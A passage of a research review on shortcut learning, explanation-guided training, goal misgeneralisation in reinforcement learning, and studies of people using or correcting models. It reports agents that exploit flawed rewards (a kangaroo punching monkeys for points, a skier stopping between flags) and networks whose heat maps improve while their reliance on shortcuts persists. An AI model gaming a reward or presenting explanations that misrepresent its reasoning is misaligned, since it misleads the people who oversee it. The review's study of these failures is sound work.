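Schramowski and colleagues also returned to the horse pictures with the source tag, using five categories from the PASCAL collection. Marking the tag as irrelevant removed it from the heat maps and lowered test accuracy from 78% to 73%. Accuracy should drop when a network stops using a clue that works on the test pictures, but it could also drop because the network became worse for some other reason. A clean heat map doesn't prove that the network stopped using the tag either. Pasting the tag onto other pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, directly tests whether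 the network depends on it.

### Better-looking explanations without better behaviour

A model trained to correct its explanations can learn to change the explanation without changing how it makes predictions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested how often this happens. They pasted clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto small photographs and trained networks to name the clothing. The training pictures contained one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in a corner, a background whose subject corresponded to the type of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. In the shifted test set, it matched in 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten types of clothing.

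The networks received the outline of the clothing through one of four additions to the ordinary loss:

- Sufficiency also trains the network on pictures that show the clothing on a plain background.
- Uncertainty trains it to give all ten answers equal probability when something covers the clothing.
- Invariance penalises the share of a gradient heat map that lies outside the clothing.
- Alignment rewards a heat map that resembles the outline.

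Sufficiency and uncertainty change the pictures, as CAIPI does, while invariance and alignment act on the explanation, as the right-reasons penalty does.

The methods that act on the explanation improved the heat maps most, raising the share on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with a smaller improvement in the heat maps. Nearly all of this came from sufficiency, since uncertainty rarely helped.

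The averages hide large differences between shortcuts. Sufficiency worked best against the coloured square and the strongly correlated backgrounds, because isolating the clothing removes both. Gains were weaker and less regular against the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains. When the training data contained no shortcut, none of the additions made a noteworthy difference. The gains are somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues report each method at the strength that did best on the shifted test, which a developer without shifted data couldn't identify.

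To measure reliance directly, they tested the networks on pictures that showed only the clothing and on pictures that showed only the shortcut. If A_FG and A_SC are the two accuracies, the preference for the clothing is

Φ = A_FG − A_SC.

Sufficiency moved networks towards the clothing most reliably, again for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less regular effects.

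Another result suggests that the explanations had changed more than the networks. Training on gradient heat maps also improved other gradient-based explanations, but it brought less improvement to those from LIME and similar methods, which alter the picture and record how the output changes. If a network had stopped using the background, these methods should have shown it too.

There are at least two ways for this to happen. Like other constraints on gradients, the penalty of Ross and colleagues covers only small changes to the stamp. Let t be the darkness of the stamp, from 0 for no stamp to 1 for a fully printed one, and suppose the stamp adds

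4(3t² − 2t³)

to the log-odds of arthritis. The gradient of this expression is 24t(1 − t), which is zero at t = 0 and at t = 1. If every training film has either no stamp or a complete one, the penalty is zero on all of them. Yet adding a stamp raises the log-odds by 4, enough to move a film from a 12% probability of arthritis to 88%. Only a half-printed stamp would reveal the dependence.

Invariance has a different loophole, because it penalises the *share* of the heat map outside the clothing. Suppose a network is equally sensitive to the clothing and the background, so half of the map lies outside the clothing. If the network becomes nine times as sensitive to small details of the clothing, the outside share falls to 10%, but the background still influences the output as much as before.

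Heat maps from a late layer, such as the ones Schramowski and colleagues used, may also place evidence from the corner over the joint, because each position in that layer combines information from a wide area of the image. Marking the corner then wouldn't cover that evidence. None of these experiments establishes which route real networks take.

The most instructive case in the DFKI benchmark tested all four additions together against a coloured square that matched the answer 95% of the time. The network became more accurate under the shift and relied more on the clothing. Its heat maps concentrated on the clothing but became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by blanking out pixels in order of their supposed importance and checking how soon the answer changed. They interpret the drop as a sign that training shifted the heat maps towards the clothing more than it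 shifted the network's reliance on it. The uncorrected network's maps could be more faithful because they pointed at the square that network was using.

In this loop, the person decides when to stop by looking at the explanations. A radiologist who no longer sees the stamp highlighted will conclude that her corrections have worked, even though the stamp may still have some influence. She also loses the evidence that first made her suspicious.

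The right-reasons penalty fully restored the accuracy of Ross and colleagues' network, so penalties on explanations can change behaviour. Dembinsky and colleagues consider such penalties useful when the target heat map reflects the real cause of the answer, as in a study of cracks in materials that based its targets on the physical stress around the crack tip. They also cite an earlier study by Viviano and colleagues, which found that these penalties sometimes helped under a shift and sometimes did harm without one, and that better-placed heat maps didn't guarantee better accuracy. A developer therefore needs a behavioural test, such as removing the stamp, whatever the heat map looks like after training.

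### Gender classification

Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, compared CAIPI, the right-reasons penalty and a combination of the two. They used 1,830 photographs, each showing one person, whom an author had labelled male or female. Classifiers for this task often rely on the surroundings, so they treated everything outside the person's outline as irrelevant. In each round, the program chose five photographs and corrected the explanations.

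The heat maps improved, most of all with CAIPI. In its best run, a measure of overlap between the heat map and the person, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose from 0.32 to 0.50. In the same run, accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. Only two of the 22 runs had higher accuracy than the uncorrected network, and the better one reached 75.4%. (This gain may be a single photograph. The two figures match 88 and 89 correct answers out of 118, which is also the number of photographs missing from the split that the study lists.)

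Satriani and colleagues also report that errors were fairer after that CAIPI run, with women's share of the misclassified people falling from 53.8% to 52.0%. But the total number of errors rose, so the model misclassified more women than before, about 18% of all test photographs compared with about 14%.

The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the surroundings were presumably about as informative in both. Lower accuracy could mean that the network had stopped using the surroundings, which might help it elsewhere, or that the altered photographs had made it worse. These two explanations are hard to tell apart without a test on photographs where the surroundings are misleading.

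The choice of photographs had a clearer effect. Showing the simulated user photographs that the network classified correctly and with high confidence usually worked better than showing uncertain ones. This fits the argument of Popordanoska and colleagues that when a learner queries only uncertain cases, the user doesn't see its confident mistakes. Here the network gave the right answers, but presumably often for the wrong reasons, which selecting photographs by uncertainty would have missed.

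### Guidance combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a network to images with tiny changes chosen to make it fail. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, added heat maps to this method. Their loss rewards a network for keeping its answers and heat maps the same under attack, and for producing heat maps that resemble a guide. To save the cost of annotation, they used a greyscale copy of each image as the guide instead of a person's correction, so a bright patch of sky counts as more relevant than a dark dog.

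The study trained each network on one of four photograph collections and tested it on the other three. Over the 12 combinations, accuracy averaged 65.9% with the study's method, which uses a guide to tell the network where to look, and 61.5% with ordinary training. A much simpler method, which penalises all input gradients and needs no guide, averaged 63.5%, so nearly half of the gain is available without the guide. The study also ranks its method above two others that use explanations, but some of the figures for those two look like copying errors, because they are identical to two decimal places when the training and test collections are swapped.

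Attack resistance came mostly from the adversarial part, since networks without the greyscale guide resisted attacks about equally well. Chen and colleagues didn't run the same comparison on new collections, so the guide's contribution there is unknown.

Replacing the greyscale guide with human-labelled guides for one training collection raised accuracy on the three other collections from 38.2% to 40.2%, from 39.0% to 45.4%, and from 46.6% to 56.8%. Adding heavy random noise to the greyscale guide lowered accuracy by one to six points. In this experiment, at least, the quality of the guidance on explanations considerably affected how well the networks performed on unfamiliar photographs.

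### Simulated people with perfect outlines

In most of these experiments, nobody corrected explanations by hand. Ross and colleagues had placed the grey squares themselves, so they knew where they were. Teso and Kersting simulated a user who gave only correct labels and found every wrongly highlighted part. Schramowski and colleagues made the same assumption in their benchmark tests. Dembinsky and colleagues had exact outlines from the way they built their pictures, and Satriani and colleagues took theirs from existing annotations. Teso and Kersting also gave students a questionnaire about trust, but the students did not correct any explanations.

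Simulated users allow hundreds of experiments, which show what a method can achieve with ideal feedback. These experiments don't show whether a real person would notice the shortcut in the heat map. People in Adebayo and colleagues' study often didn't reject a model that relied on a spurious signal, even when they saw explanations of it. Simulated users also don't get tired, draw careless outlines, or change their standards over many films.

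Some human errors should do little harm. In the knee example, a radiologist could overlook the stamp on most films, as long as more than one film in eight received a corrected copy. Teso and Kersting suggest giving altered copies less weight when the corrections may be unreliable. A consistent mistake, such as always striking out a bone texture that does indicate arthritis, is more serious because further corrections strengthen it. Random noise, like that added by Chen and colleagues to their guides, doesn't reproduce this kind of mistake.

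Even perfectly drawn outlines also limit what a person can express. She can mark the joint and leave out the stamp, but she can't separate a bone's shape from its brightness, because both are in the same place. The outlines in the gender study included each person's clothes, so a network that relied only on clothing could have had an ideal heat map.

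## Experiments with agents in changed environments

An agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, takes a series of actions that affect what it observes next. This differs from a classifier, whose answer about one film has no effect on which film comes next. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions during training and receives a numerical reward for some of the results. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward.

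Small errors can have large consequences. Suppose a robot arm has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one. That mistake may leave the arm in a position that never came up in training, where its error rate could be much higher. Training also changes the data the agent learns from, because an agent with a new policy visits different places.

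### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can earn full reward in training while learning the wrong goal. In a new environment, it may then earn little of its training reward R because it acts competently, but as if it were maximising some other reward R′. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

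To make the distinction precise, they compare two probabilities for the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first formula averages over possible goals R, and the second over fixed policies d that pursue no goal. In both, η is a prior weight. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low but p_agent is larger than p_device on average. In a small grid world, this test put the probability of goal-directedness above 0.99 for an agent that walked to the goal's old position, and at 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting position changed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments.

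Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so this is another case of underspecification, even though the reward was correct.

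Developers can fix this without an explanation of the agent's behavior. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find the coin anywhere even when its position in training varied only within the last fifth of the level. But the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on location. Developers also have to know what to vary. The CoinRun levels already differed in many ways, but not in the coin's position.

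They could learn this from an explanation, but only if it describes the right part of the agent. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and a gradient heat map of its output highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Someone who saw these results would expect the agent to run to the wall and stay there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, because the actor had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall.

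### A paddle that follows the ball

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. Learning agents had long outscored people at this game, but Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that their agents hardly relied on the ball.

In the game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable clue. Heat maps of ordinary deep networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the networks were playing sensibly, but didn't show how they used each object.

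Delfosse and colleagues found the dependence with an agent whose policy passes through named concepts. It extends the bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues built for knee films, and works in three steps:

1. An object detector, ω, turns the last few frames into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. A fixed set of readable functions, μ, computes relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them.
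3. A decision tree, ρ, chooses an action from those values.

The whole policy is π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s))), where s is the recent frames. Decision trees are hard to train on rewards directly, so the researchers trained a small neural network to choose the actions and then fitted a tree to imitate it. The tree then chooses the actions during play, so the path through its branches is the computation that produced each action. In a skiing game, for example, one path led to "right" because the flag on the left was more than 15 pixels away.

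In Pong, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. To confirm this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play. They then deleted the opponent from the list of objects, so that the tree could not use it, and compared the results. A Pong score is the number of points won minus the number lost, in a game to 21:

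| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent's paddle hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep network | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| Bottleneck agent, uncorrected | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
| Bottleneck agent, corrected | 17.5 | Still able to play |

In the ordinary game, random play scores −20.7 and a human player scores 14.6. The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is much smaller than the variation between runs, so nobody could have told from the ordinary score that the correction mattered. The correction also did not reduce performance on familiar data, because an agent needs only the ball's position to return it.

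As in the pneumonia project, a readable model revealed a problem that opaque models shared, but here a simple test confirmed it in both.

The example favours the method in several ways. Delfosse and colleagues chose the deletions themselves, so it doesn't show that other people would notice the problem. They also removed other concepts they considered irrelevant, such as colour, so the two bottleneck agents differ in more than the opponent's paddle. The detector read the positions of objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. A detector that learned from images might guess the flickering ball's position from the opponent's paddle, and the agent would then still depend on the paddle through the position reported for the ball. The researchers did test agents with missed objects and random errors in position, and most learned about as well as before, but random errors don't reproduce this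 dependence on the paddle. The list of objects and relations also can't describe the walls of a maze, which an agent needs to know about in games such as Ms. Pac-Man.

### When the reward is wrong

Named concepts also let people add to the reward. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys because that earns more points. Unlike in CoinRun, the reward itself is wrong, so training on more varied levels wouldn't help. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

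The skiing game took two attempts. The agent has to pass between pairs of flags but is rewarded for this only at the end, so it is hard to tell which actions earned the reward. The researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags. The concepts in this reward were easy to understand, but the agent learned to stop between the flags. The researchers then added a reward for speed. Agents with the revised reward averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for uncorrected agents and −4,336 for people.

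### Atari games made easier

Pong could be an unusual case. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar failures in 17 Atari games by altering the games' memory while they ran. Most of the changes made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. If an agent does worse in an easier game, added difficulty can't be the reason.

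They also tested people on 15 of the games, with one variation of each. The study reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Scores rose on the variation in 13 of the games, but fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze that was not obviously easier.

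The agents did much worse in the changed games. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, although its average over a wider set of variations stayed above the human reference score. The other ordinary deep agents lost even more. Bottleneck agents had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. Colour changes hardly affected agents that worked from lists of objects, but most changes to gameplay still caused large losses.

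Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had relied on shortcuts. The scores alone don't establish this for every game, because they don't distinguish a wrong goal from a capability failure. An agent that has never seen a parked car may have no sensible response to one. The human players also had 15 minutes to get used to each variation, while the agents' parameters stayed fixed. The comparison is realistic for an agent that can't learn after release, but part of the human advantage may come from learning during the test.

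### Explanations as a training signal

The bottleneck agents' decision trees describe the agent to a person. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) instead used explanations to teach an agent about its task.

Their agents moved around a simulated room and had to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. In one experiment, the same object was unique in colour, shape and texture in every training room, so an agent could earn full reward by using any of the three. In the test rooms, one object had the unique colour, another the unique shape and a third the unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. (Langosco and colleagues found a similar preference in a maze. An agent trained to reach a yellow line usually went to a yellow gem instead of a red line.)

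Other agents also had to produce sentences about one of the three properties, such as shape. A program wrote the correct sentences during training. Some described the object in front of the agent, and others stated after a choice why it had been right or wrong. If w_t is the t-th word of a sentence and m is the state of the agent's memory, training added a term of this form to the usual loss:

L_explanation = −Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}, m)

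The term is small when the agent gives the correct words high probabilities. The reward for choosing an object was the same for all groups. More than 85% of the time, the agents in the test rooms chose by the property they had learned to explain, whichever of the three it was.

Separate parts of the agent produce words and choose actions, but both use the same memory. To predict the sentences, the agent has to store information about shape, which it can then use to choose an object. Lampinen and colleagues also found that agents learned to predict the sentences much faster than they learned the tasks, which fits this account. But choosing by shape is only a tendency, observed in three runs for each condition, and an agent could still describe shapes perfectly while choosing by colour.

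Explanations also helped when there was no ambiguity about the right property. In the ordinary odd-one-out task, where only one property was unique in each room, agents with explanations succeeded more than 90% of the time. Without them, agents in the three-dimensional version performed close to chance. Explanations chosen without regard to the room didn't help, and explanations that fitted the room but not the agent's behaviour helped less than ones that fitted both. Giving the agent the explanations as input, without making it predict them, didn't help either.

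An explanation of this kind describes the task, so it may not accurately describe why the agent acted. The 85% figure is based on the agents' choices in tests that did not require them to produce sentences.

The program that wrote the explanations had information about which property was supposed to matter. A developer with that information could instead have changed some of the training rooms so that the properties indicated different answers. Explanations would be more useful where such rooms are hard to produce but people can easily say which property matters. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could annotate recordings of an agent's behaviour, but their agents had no prior knowledge of language and needed many repetitions of similar sentences. The experiments don't show how many sentences a person would have to write.

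### Learning to test a new environment

The agents in that study learned from their own actions. A later study, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert. Explanations again let them generalise from training data in which several properties were perfectly correlated. This matters for language models, which learn mostly from recorded text.

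The study also tested whether agents could learn how to investigate a new environment instead of learning one fixed rule. In each episode, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a new way. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the effects, and used what it had found to make a particular variable as large as possible. In the training recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the tests, D, or a variable acting through D, had the strongest influence on E. The agents still earned close to the maximum reward, and their choices matched the expert's better than did simple rules such as repeating whichever change had produced the highest value of E.

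These agents needed no explanations in the five-variable task because they could find out which relationships held by running experiments. A similar experiment in the 2022 study was harder. Agents had a "magic wand" that could change an object's colour, shape or texture, and three trials to discover which property earned the reward. Only agents trained with explanations learned to do this.

Experimenting at test time reduces the need to foresee a shift. However, the experiments must be safe and their results visible, which would often rule out medical decisions. An agent also can't learn what its user wants by experimenting unless the user's wishes affect something the agent can observe.

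### One demonstration and a question

A household robot may have to deal with both a new environment and a new user. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, use the example of a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and then fails with a glass one. The user may want it to treat all mugs alike, or may think of the glass one as a cup and not want it when asking for a mug. Their procedure tries to find out which:

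1. The robot attempts the task, and the user reports that it failed.
2. The user demonstrates the right behaviour once, in the same scene.
3. A program edits the scene, for example by changing an object's colour or removing it, and runs the robot's policy in each edited version. It looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot's actions match the demonstration.
4. The program shows the user this counterfactual, such as the robot succeeding with a ceramic mug, and asks whether the material should matter.
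5. If the user says no, the program copies the demonstration with other materials and keeps the actions the same.
6. The program finetunes the policy on the demonstration and the copies.

The search in step 3 can be written as

minimise Σ_ij 1[φ_ij(s′) ≠ φ_ij(s)], subject to |a_t(s′) − a_t^user| < ε at every step t.

Here s is the original scene, s′ is the edited one, and φ_ij is property j of object i, such as the mug's material. The sum counts the properties that changed. To meet the condition, each of the robot's actions a_t must be within ε of the user's, so a robot that fetched the mug by a different route would not count as successful. Peng and colleagues note that other measures of similarity are possible.

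The counterfactual comes from running the actual policy, so it is reliable evidence of what the robot does in the edited scene. It shows why the robot failed, but only the user can decide whether the difference should matter, and two users can disagree about the same mug.

A single answer can replace many demonstrations. In one of the simulated environments, the objects on a tabletop could have any of 81 colours and 29 shapes. If an object's colour doesn't matter, one demonstration can supply examples in all 81 colours. If its shape doesn't matter either, one demonstration can supply examples of all 2,349 combinations. CAIPI, the method that corrects classifiers with altered copies of examples, saves effort in the same way.

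### What the users got right

Peng and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people identify why a robot failed. They collected 240 responses from 20 people in three simulated environments, where the tasks were to move to a goal, to unlock a door with a key, and to pick up an object and put it on another. Participants watched the robot fail and named the cause, first without a counterfactual and then with one. They were more accurate with counterfactuals in all three environments (p < 0.001), and the gain was largest in the tabletop environment, which had the most possible causes. In a pilot study in that environment, five people without counterfactuals did no better than chance at identifying the properties relevant to the task. Some included too many properties, and others didn't realise that an object could look different next time.

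In the procedure Peng and colleagues describe, participants answered first without the counterfactual and then with it, so part of the improvement may come from having a second try. The counterfactual also nearly shows the answer, since it differs from the original scene in the property the user has to name.

The decision about relevance was harder. In some tasks the changed property mattered, for example when the instruction was to go to the blue object and the counterfactual showed a red one. Participants correctly rejected these counterfactuals 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, using their answers would have taught the robot to ignore something the task depended on. The researchers had assigned these goals, so people might make fewer mistakes about their own goals.

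More accurate feedback made finetuning more efficient, and MIT's *A faster way to teach a robot* reports that the robots needed fewer demonstrations than with other methods. But instead of the participants' individual answers, these finetuning runs used a program that chose the right property as often as the participants had and otherwise chose at random. A program also supplied the demonstrations for the counterfactuals. The experiment estimates how much a given level of accuracy helps, but nobody took a robot through the whole procedure from failure to repair.

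### When nobody has a list of causes

The procedure requires a list of the properties that might matter and a way to edit each one realistically. If the robot fails because a table is slippery, and friction isn't on the list, no counterfactual will reveal the cause. In the user study, some failures occurred because an object's location had changed, and location was not an editable property. The correct response in those cases was "none", from which a user can learn that the cause isn't on the list, but not what it is.

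A longer list makes the search take more computation. With four objects on the tabletop, each with one of 29 shapes and 81 colours, there are 432 ways to change a single property and about 79,000 ways to change two. Peng and colleagues searched exhaustively and used privileged information about the objects to limit the work. They acknowledge that this may be impractical in a cluttered home, and suggest learning from earlier tasks which properties tend to cause failures. Users may also have preferences they can't express by answering the yes-or-no question, such as accepting blue and green mugs but not red ones.

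*It's Not Just More Demos* (2026), a more recent robotics paper, avoids some of these requirements by auditing the policy in simulation instead of using failed runs. It creates pairs of scenes to estimate which nuisance variations change the policy's actions, and uses the results to decide which real or synthetic examples to add. This avoids letting a real robot fail, which can be slow, expensive and dangerous. But the method still needs a simulator that can produce the variations, and it assumes from the start that they are irrelevant to the task, whereas Peng and colleagues ask the user whether they are.

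*Mulligan* (2026) generates corrections without a list of properties. After a real robot fails at a task such as inserting a marker or threading a nut, the operator can reset the scene to its starting state and demonstrate the whole task. The study calls this a counterfactual demonstration, but it shows what a person would have done in the same scene, not what would have needed to change for the robot to succeed. The method can therefore help with causes nobody has named, including friction. However, each correction requires a full demonstration, and the operator doesn't learn which property caused the failure, so a program can't turn that one demonstration into thousands.

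## Experiments with people who use or teach a model

Doctors may use a fixed classifier's predictions when they make decisions, or they may correct the classifier so that it changes. Most of the correction experiments described earlier simulated the people, but other researchers have studied real people.

Studies with people measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse. Satisfaction is whether people like an explanation or find it useful. Understanding is whether they can predict the model's output or tell that it has learned the wrong rule. Researchers can also check whether the explanation led to a better decision or a better model, but they need correct answers to do this, and in the open setting they need them for unfamiliar cases. An explanation can improve any of these outcomes without improving the others.

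### Decisions about younger defendants

Earlier studies had mostly found that a person with a model's help does better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, suspected that people would have more to contribute when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. They tested this idea on three data sets:

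- Pretrial release. The records of 40,551 American defendants, with the task of predicting who would break the terms of their release before trial.
- Reoffending. The COMPAS data on 7,214 defendants, with the task of predicting who would reoffend within two years.
- Professions. A collection of 205,360 short online biographies, with the task of telling psychologists, physicians, surgeons, teachers and professors apart.

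Liu and colleagues trained a simple linear model for each task on only part of the data. The pretrial model learned from defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model from those aged 26 or over, and the profession model from biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies served as the shifted cases. The researchers chose these splits because they produced large drops in accuracy. On the final test cases, accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for defendants and about 7 for biographies.

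For each task, they recruited 1,296 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs for pay. Each person judged ten familiar cases and ten shifted ones. One group worked without any help from the model, and its results show how people and models compare on their own:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, shifted cases | Model, shifted cases |
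|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

(The model's figures here cover only the cases that this group happened to see. Guessing would give 50% in the defendant tasks and 20% for professions.)

In all three tasks, every group of people did significantly worse than the model alone on familiar cases. On shifted cases, no group did significantly better than the model. People who judged short biographies still did worse than the model, while people who judged younger defendants did about as well.

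The accuracy gap between people and the model shrank after the shift in nearly every group, which Liu and colleagues see as promising. But it also shrank in the group that had no help. In the pretrial task, people without help were 7.5 points less accurate than the model on familiar defendants and 0.9 points more accurate on younger ones. Their accuracy fell by five points, but the model's fell further. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that people were correcting the model's mistakes.

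### Following wrong predictions

Liu and colleagues looked for such corrections by measuring how often people gave the same answer as the model when it was wrong. In the pretrial task, people in all six groups did this significantly less often for younger defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at recognising the model's mistakes after a shift.

However, three of the six groups couldn't see the predictions while they made their decisions. One of those three had never seen a prediction, so any agreement with the model in that group came from separate judgements that happened to match. The lower agreement may mean that people wouldn't have made the model's mistakes about younger defendants themselves. That would still be useful to a court, but it wouldn't require anyone to recognise a mistake. The result was also less consistent elsewhere, with a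 significant difference in three of the six groups in the reoffending task and only in the group without help in the profession task.

For both younger defendants and short biographies, people who saw the model's predictions agreed with wrong ones significantly more often than people who had no help. In the profession task, their overall accuracy still rose, because the model was right much more often than the people were. In the defendant tasks, where the model was hardly better than guessing on shifted cases, the predictions made no significant difference to accuracy.

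### Explanations that people could experiment with

The groups got different kinds of help. A static explanation showed the model's prediction and coloured the features that counted for or against it. An interactive explanation also let people change a defendant's age or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. Liu and colleagues expected interactive explanations to help people find flaws in the model's reasoning. Some groups had an explanation only while they practised on five or six examples, and others also had one during the 20 real decisions.

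Interactive explanations didn't make people significantly more accurate than static ones, and didn't make them less likely to follow wrong predictions. But in both defendant tasks, people rated the help they got while deciding as more useful when it was interactive. Someone who compared the two designs only by questionnaire would have chosen the interactive one. People also took longer with the interactive design, about 12 minutes instead of 7.

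Liu and colleagues also asked people which features had most influenced their own decisions about defendants. Those who had experimented with the model were more likely to name age and type of offence in the pretrial task, and race and sex in the reoffending task. In the pretrial task, they were less likely to name previous convictions, one of the three features most strongly correlated with the outcome. This suggests that people may have used the interactive tool to explore ideas they already had, although this part of the study was exploratory and race does correlate with the recorded outcome in the COMPAS data.

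In a pilot study, 15 students thought aloud as they worked, and one disagreed with how the pretrial model used violent offences. The model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would keep to the terms of release, but the student thought it should be the other way round. Liu and colleagues suggest that the pattern may exist because people facing serious charges have more to lose. A doctor would be right to object to the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, but the student may have been rejecting a pattern that would also hold for new defendants. An explanation can show the doctor and the student what the model relies on, but they have to work out for themselves whether the relationship will continue to hold.

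The experiment can't separate the effect of explanations from that of predictions, because everyone who saw predictions saw them with explanations. It also doesn't show what people would do if they knew about the shift. Liu and colleagues suggest that a system could show users how similar each case is to the training data. They also point to a study by Chiang and Yin, from about the same time, of how people rely on a model when they know about a distribution shift.

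### Judging a learner by its reasons

Someone who teaches a model has to decide when it has learned enough. Teso and Kersting tested whether explanations help people judge this by giving their questionnaire to 17 undergraduates on an introductory deep learning course. They told the students the correct rule for a toy task: a black-and-white image of three by three pixels is positive if both top corners are white.

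The students then followed three training sessions of five rounds each, in which a program made predictions and an annotator supplied the right labels. The images, predictions and labels were identical in all three sessions. The program got the first three images wrong and the last two right. The first session had no explanations. In the second, highlighted pixels showed the program settling on the two top corners from the fourth round onwards. In the third, the highlights never settled on the corners. The table gives the share of students who answered yes to each question:

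| Question | No explanations | Explanations reach the right rule | Explanations stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the program learn to classify images correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten random images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

For the question about the rule, these percentages represent six, eleven and two students. The numbers are small, but the difference between eleven and two is large, and the same students answered each time. Their inferences were also sensible, because two correct answers in a row are weak evidence that a program has learned a rule, and even weaker evidence if it seems to be using the wrong pixels.

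The students had an easier job than the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study who had to notice a signal they hadn't been told about. The students knew the right rule and only had to compare it with the highlights. The highlights were also scripted, so there was no real model for them to misrepresent. Dembinsky and colleagues found that correcting heat maps can improve the maps more than the network's behaviour. A teacher looking at such maps would see something like the second session, but the network might still rely on the wrong evidence.

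In answer to the last question, fewer than half of the students said they still wanted to test the program when the explanations looked wrong, presumably because they had made up their minds. If the fault lay in the explanation method, only a test would have revealed it.

### Feedback and the impression of progress

People who teach a model also judge whether it is improving. They often like having some control over a system, but it is hard to tell whether they like the control itself or the improvements it brings. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* by falsely telling many participants that a system would learn from their feedback. The system never changed and was right on 80% of cases in every round.

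In the first experiment, 107 crowdworkers reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which the system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some people only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Some in each group had to wait 45 seconds between rounds for a fake update. The system never used any feedback, but the people who waited slightly agreed that "The system correctly uses my feedback", with an average rating of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7.

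People who redrew the boxes were significantly more likely to think that the system had got worse over time. But neither their trust in it nor their estimates of its accuracy differed significantly from those of people who only marked right and wrong. (For the estimates, the p-value was 0.050, at the usual threshold.) These results support a weaker claim than Honeycutt and colleagues' conclusion that correcting plain errors lowers people's trust in a system and their estimates of its accuracy. An earlier version of the experiment had found both effects, and the new analysis reuses that version's data for two of the four groups.

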